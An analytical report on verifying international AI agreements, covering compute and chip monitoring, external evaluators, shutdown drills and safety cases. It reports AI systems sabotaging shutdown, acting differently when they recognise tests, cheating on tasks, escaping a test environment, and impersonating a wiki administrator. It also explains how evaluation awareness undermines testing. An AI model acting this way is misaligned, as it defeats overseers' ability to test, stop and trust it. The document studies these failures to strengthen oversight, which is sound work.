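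Electricity records can help identify AI data centres where a utility company cooperates, because these centres use power at a steady rate all day, whereas most businesses use less at night. But aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore a reason to visit a site, but it is not evidence of a forbidden run.

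All this is harder if a country hides a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. The 29,000 chips in the example are within this range, and a site with 10,000 chips could finish the same run in 290 days. A limit of 10^26 operations is therefore close to the lowest that outsiders could enforce against a determined state. Faisal reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that.

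People may be more useful than satellites for finding hidden sites. Baker and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence, all of which governments could begin soon. A cluster of 29,000 chips needs engineers, builders and electricians, any of whom might reveal it. But a small site needs fewer people, and some governments can frighten workers into silence.

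### How soon these methods could work

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and conducted 18 expert interviews. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They found plausible ways to address every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Nobody had yet built most of the proposed designs or tested them under attack.

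Harack and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could split a training run among distant data centres with almost no loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and spies would use the same systems. Under these assumptions, states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

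The main estimates differ partly because they cover different things:

| What would be ready | How soon | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Location, user and use checks on exported chips | About one year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| New features inside chips, in wide use | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
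| Verifiable rules on data-centre computing | Within about five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Hardware checks that rival states could rely on | From two years to never | UN Scientific Advisory Board |

The time estimates for devices outside the chip seem optimistic to the extent that they leave out politics. Engineers may be able to build a network tap in months, but rival governments would still have to agree on its design, inspect it and let it into their data centres.

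The Board reports estimates for hardware checks between states that range from "tens of millions of dollars and two years" to "total impossibility". It does not report how many experts hold each view, and neither does the Panel when it covers loss of control. Scientific assessors could be more helpful by asking experts about each method separately, since someone who thinks rival states will never trust the data a chip reports about itself may still think they could trust a power meter.

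Experiments should narrow the range further. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat its safeguards, has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has reason to favour verification. Lucid's arrangement is a good model because attacks by a device's maker alone are weak evidence that the device is secure. Both projects are still tiny compared with a cluster of 29,000 chips.

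In a July 2026 statement quoted by Fortune (2026), some people at AI companies said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

### Secrecy, surveillance and sovereignty

Developers worry that inspectors will steal their models, and governments worry about exposing military secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. This seems achievable for a model's contents, which hashes and a neutral data centre could protect. A data centre's location and capacity are harder to keep secret because a registry records them, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that they too may reveal sensitive information. Harack and colleagues suggest that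 governments build AI data centres away from advanced military equipment to limit what else visiting inspectors see.

Monitoring chips could also become a way of monitoring people. Shavit left consumer chips out because he thought that enforcing rules on every computer would mean policing citizens' own machines, which he considered unacceptable. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act also excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Excluding consumer chips seems right, but it leaves a gap because the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones.

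Devices that can stop a chip are more dangerous than devices that only measure it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Without such a rule, a government could use the devices against a rival's economy, and no rival would agree to install them.

A state may also regard inspections as interference in its domestic affairs. States have sometimes accepted such interference when it was mutual. Russia, for example, let American inspectors examine its missiles because Russian inspectors could examine American ones. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would help Washington locate exported chips but would not help Beijing locate chips in the United States. China denounced the American chip measures in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Avellar and Grunewald think methods for checking exports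 could also help to monitor international agreements. The technology could probably do both, but a country that first encounters it as a tool of American export control may be slower to accept it as neutral.

### Suppliers and better algorithms

The concentration of the chip industry makes registries possible, but it also makes verification depend on a few companies. Nvidia and its Chinese rival Huawei might have to help add new features to chips. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would have much reason to trust the other country's supplier, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A manufacturer could therefore hide a back door that inspectors would never find.

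Devices outside the chip address this problem better. A network tap or power meter does not need the most advanced circuits, so rival states could make one together in an older factory, or test samples until both were satisfied. Owners can also add these devices to existing chips. For both reasons, they seem the most promising technical basis for an agreement between the United States and China.

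More efficient algorithms are a harder problem, because they reduce the number of chips that a violator needs. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year, a model that once took 29,000 chips for 100 days will take about 3,600 chips for the same period after three years, and the data centre will be too small for satellites to find reliably. A treaty that keeps its limit at 10^26 operations would then permit increasingly capable models, while lowering the limit would require inspectors to check more chips and look for smaller buildings. Existing proposals for a ban already set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 290 chips for 100 days, and those chips would fit in three shipping containers.

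Governments could also try to slow algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses having inspectors review training runs for new methods and check the training data. But inspectors can review only what runs on the chips they monitor, and a violator could develop better algorithms in a small secret data centre and use them there. Compute limits therefore seem more useful for gaining time than as a permanent solution, and they will be most useful if governments use that time to develop other checks.

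### Why counting compute does not show control

Measuring the computation used to train a model does not show that people control it. A model that stops when told to may take as many operations to train as one that finds a way around the order. Complete hardware records for the models in the Hugging Face break-in would have shown how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, but not that the agents would leave their test environment.

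*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous systems until an international body had approved a safety case for them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Because the science of AI safety is still undeveloped, the paper uses limits on training compute as a substitute. Baker and colleagues warn that even if inspectors can prove a training run stayed below a limit, someone still has to determine whether the limit addresses the danger.

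Hardware checks can nevertheless make tests of control more trustworthy. If the model on a developer's chips has the same hash as the one inspectors tested, the inspectors at least know that they tested the right model.

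## Verifying how AI systems behave and whether people can stop them

Once inspectors know they have the right model, they can give it tasks and watch what it does. Suppose they run an AI agent 1,000 times, order it to stop partway through each task, and it stops every time. They learn a good deal about how it behaves in those tasks. How much they learn about its behaviour elsewhere depends on some simple statistics and on whether the agent could detect that it was being tested.

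### What 1,000 clean runs establish

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an AI agent completes n test runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.3%, so an agent given a million tasks a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, testers would need three million runs without a failure.

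Testers may also have fewer independent runs than they think. Suppose they write 20 scenarios and run each one 50 times. If the agent responds to a given scenario much the same way each time, the testers have 20 independent results rather than 1,000, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 14%.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test, and long tasks differ from short ones. An agent that takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps will do so in about 0.1% of ten-step tasks but in 39% of 5,000-step tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports, for example, that a model the company had trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

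### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It undermines the rule of three, which assumes that tests are a fair sample of the model's behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when it takes a task to be real, the runs in which it recognises the test provide no information about its failure rate in real use, so testers can apply the rule only to the remaining runs.

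| Share of 1,000 tests that the model recognises | Informative runs | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Testers seldom know whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Its written reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the task looks like a test, but a model may also detect a test without any such remark appearing there.

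Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the standard laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. In 2015, American regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers found the discrepancy, which years of laboratory tests had missed, by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

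Experimental evidence indicates that AI models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that a new kind of training cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made them break fewer rules. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

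The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before release, after taking steps to protect users' privacy. OpenAI reports that models recognise these tests less often and that the method improved its estimates of risk. For agents, it simulates the tools so that tests don't trigger real actions such as payments. That is sensible, but a model may recognise a simulated bank more easily than a replayed conversation.

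### Outside tests and joint tests

An outside evaluator has less reason than a developer to stop testing once the results look good, and may think of tests that the developer did not. Someone still has to interpret the results. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the answer depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the model's cheating. Quoting a single figure from such an evaluation without that caveat would mislead people. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

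Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may begin while a company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. For example, testing a model will not reveal that the company has forgotten to monitor some copies of it.

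When government AI institutes in several countries run the same test through their international network and get the same result, a government need not rely on one laboratory or one company. In the network's first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, its tendency to make up facts, and its performance in several languages. In 2025 the network tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises mainly help show how much a result depends on the details of the method. They are weaker as a check on frontier developers, because the institutes can test only the models they can get access to, and China was not a founding member of the network.

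### Outside access in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies. The arrangements differ a good deal in what evaluators can see and what they may publish.

Anthropic gave six METR staff a workspace, company equipment and internal tools, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it shows more to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), though it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

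Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would offer similar access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail and acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to subvert people's control of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for METR and Goodfire.

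| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Its own reports, with some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
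| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests, for six weeks | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models | Findings as the work proceeds, though the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

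If Transluce finds a serious failure in a model OpenAI has not released, it can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. This restriction matters most because Apollo Research expects some of the worst failures to arise in unreleased models. However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and office space, and it can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

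Limits on conversations with staff are another problem. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. She thinks employees are valuable because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI acted voluntarily and that the assessors are credible, but that the arrangement still falls short of what Altman promised.

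The broadest and vaguest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that both companies signed in September. It includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. The White House said in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A promise to hire an auditor does not settle what the auditor may see or publish, and the agreements above show that those terms matter a great deal.

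Access alone is also not enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### Shutdown and rollback drills

Evaluators with this kind of access could check whether people can stop a system. In a shutdown drill, staff order a working agent to stop and measure how long it takes. In a rollback drill, they replace a model with an earlier version or undo what an agent has done. Unlike benchmarks, these drills test the staff, their permissions and the software as well as the model.

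A small number of drills can easily miss a real problem. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down while it worked through mathematics problems. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. If that was its true rate, a company that ran only ten drills would have had a 48% chance of seeing no sabotage, and would have needed about 40 drills for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

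Real emergencies also provide evidence of whether people can stop an AI system. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users excessively. The update had done well in standard tests, although some testers had felt that the model was slightly off. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours, which was quick for a problem of this kind but would be slow for an agent that acts once a second. A company can also roll back only the copies that it runs itself.

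### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing. This helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because internal activity may show that recognition even when the model's written output does not. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to treating a situation as artificial. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which showed that its good conduct in tests had depended partly on recognising them.

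Anthropic has also run a blind trial of such methods, in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed. This is good evidence for giving evaluators deep access, but weaker evidence that they would find an aim nobody had planted, because the teams knew there was something to find and could stop when they found it.

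Written reasoning is easier to inspect. Many models work through a problem in text before acting, and this text was a main source for METR's Hugging Face investigation. But it can leave out things that influenced the model. In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Finding no plan to break a rule in an agent's transcript is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't a problem, even though finding one is strong evidence that there is.

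### Mathematical guarantees

A proof could cover situations that nobody has tested. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues write that such a proof would need a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets that standard within the model. They also allow for weaker results, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

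Proving safety could work well for narrow systems. For example, engineers can describe a lift and its doors completely enough to prove that the doors never open between floors. Proving that an agent with internet access will not harm anyone is harder, mainly because it requires a good enough description of human society.

Even an excellent proof depends on its assumptions. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires, assuming that the processor works as documented. In 2018 other researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs read memory they should not have been able to see. The proof was still correct, but those processors did not match its assumptions, so seL4's developers had to add protection against the flaw.

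### Incident reports

Incident reports describe what systems did in the real world, or in tests that had effects outside the test environment, so artificial conditions distort them least. They can also reveal failures that no tester imagined. METR's president, Chris Painter, used the Hugging Face case and patterns across the industry to argue for anticipating such incidents better (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

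Reports of failures are a poor basis for estimating how often they happen, because companies do not notice or disclose all of them. Techdirt reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. At one point they imitated an administrator's username by swapping one letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, says that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of the filters that block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology.

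If one company reports ten incidents and another none, the second may be safer, less watchful or less honest. Regulators can tell which explanation is right only if they also know how many tasks each company's AI agents carried out and how it looks for failures. A duty to report encourages honesty but does much less to uncover incidents that nobody noticed. California's SB 53, for example, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

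### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Unlike test results alone, a safety case shows which conclusion each result supports, so critics can attack the weakest step. Anthropic has published arguments of this kind since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

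The August argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. Anthropic holds that its models probably lack strong abilities that they could conceal, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment across a model's whole behaviour is very unlikely. It is much less sure of its safeguards, which it thinks are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such hidden misalignment exists. The argument therefore depends heavily on that misalignment being absent, or on the models being too weak to do much with it.

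Anthropic has four reasons to think its current models have no hidden misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It rates two of these as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two as making it only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can still justify "very unlikely" if their errors are unrelated. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts at 50% and each reason cuts the odds of misalignment to a third. Four independent reasons lower the probability to about 1%, but if a shared flaw makes them equivalent to a single reason, it falls only to 25%. Evaluation awareness could be such a flaw, since it would distort tests of both earlier and current models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

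In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

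The outside evaluators' finding of low risk depends on the systems' limited capabilities, so it will go out of date, perhaps soon. A system that is safe only because it cannot do much will not stay safe as it becomes more capable, though a well-aligned one may. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The July models are a poor guide to those Anthropic was using by the end of the year.

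The conditions of the review also limit what it can prove. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and agreed to do it before METR got its employee-like access. They could find gaps in the argument but could not look for misalignment themselves. To its credit, Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted this critical review, though it could have done either. Still, while a company has a veto, outsiders cannot know whether the published reviews are typical of the ones evaluators write.

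METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but relied on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests, because Anthropic's case depended on a small and badly framed staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of this kind, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In all three reviews, the outside reviewers accepted the conclusion but disputed something important about how Anthropic had reached it, so a government that reads only the conclusions will miss most of what the reviews contribute.

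### Whether layers of imperfect evidence are enough

Some people think that nobody can verify an AI system's behaviour well enough to rely on it when the stakes are high. The rule of three gives them a strong argument. Under this rule, 1,000 tests without a failure establish, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That limit is useless if a failure could kill millions of people, and no feasible number of tests would bring it low enough. Systems may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and developers replace models before anyone has finished studying them.

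The usual answer is that aviation could not prove its safety by testing alone either, yet it became very safe. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. Instead, they combine several kinds of evidence. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each system thousands of times and calculate how often all three would fail together. Inspections, audits of the design process and incident reports then help catch their mistakes.

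The calculation fails when one cause defeats every layer. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew had no procedure for this because the designers had considered it practically impossible, and 112 people died. Evidence about AI systems seems more vulnerable to a shared cause of failure than hydraulic pipes. A model that can tell when it is being tested could pass a developer's evaluation, an outside evaluation, a joint test by five governments and a shutdown drill, all for the same reason. Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output.

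Another set of behavioural tests therefore adds less than examining the model's internals, recording its real use, or limiting what it can access. For limited and reversible harms, this kind of evidence is probably already good enough, since incident reports will expose a bad estimate before it does much damage. For irreversible catastrophes, the sceptics seem right that today's methods are not good enough. The strongest reason for reassurance in METR's October review was that the models were not capable of doing enough harm, and developers are working hard to make models more capable, which would remove that reassurance.

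In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the debate about verification is premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses and gather evidence about them, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Her objection to vague claims is persuasive for broad ones, such as that misalignment is unlikely. But some narrow claims can be checked now, including how long it takes to stop an agent and whether a company's monitors cover every copy of a model.

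### Using secret evidence in an international assessment

The Panel and the Safety Report team review published work, some of which depends on redacted evidence. If they leave those findings out, they ignore some of the best-informed work on frontier models, but if they report them like any others, they vouch for claims that neither they nor their readers can check.

Scientific assessment bodies could start by reporting, alongside each conclusion, how much of the evidence is public. Evaluators already provide some of the information needed. METR, for example, describes what kinds of material a company has redacted. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its evaluations using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo Research has negotiated the right to explain publicly how the limits it faced affected its work. METR also publishes reviews of both the original and revised versions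 of some company reports, including Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), so readers can see what changed after criticism.

An assessor might then write of the October review: "One outside evaluator judged the risk from this company's July 2026 models to be low, mainly because their capabilities were limited. The evaluator did not test the models for this review, it saw evidence that the company has not published, and its judgement does not cover later models." This would probably count as limited evidence on the IPCC's confidence scale, however well the evaluators did their work, because only one team did the analysis and nobody else could repeat it.

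Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. So company secrecy need not always keep the main evidence from evaluators. A finding about four companies is also more useful to an assessor than a finding about one, especially if a second evaluator with separate funding reaches the same result.

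Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The European Medicines Agency does something similar for medicines when it reads a company's confidential data and publishes an assessment report without the commercially sensitive parts. For AI, the public could read a summary, qualified scientists could read more under a confidentiality agreement, and a few evaluators could see everything. OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's full findings, but no government or international body has been promised them.

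The Panel could ask a few of its members to read restricted evidence and tell the others whether it supports the public conclusion. This would be quick, but it would fit poorly with a mandate to review existing research, and governments would argue about which countries' members could read an American company's secrets. The Panel might do better to rely on outside evaluators and set conditions for citing them: public terms of access, no company veto, a description of every important redaction, and a date after which the finding expires.

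Evaluators could also make secrecy temporary. They could publish a hash of the full report alongside the redacted version, and the company could agree to release the full text after a year or two, when most of its training secrets would be out of date. Anyone could then use the hash to check that the text had not changed. The full evidence would come too late for the original decision, but other scientists could check whether the evaluators had judged it well, and later assessors could give their work more or less weight as a result.
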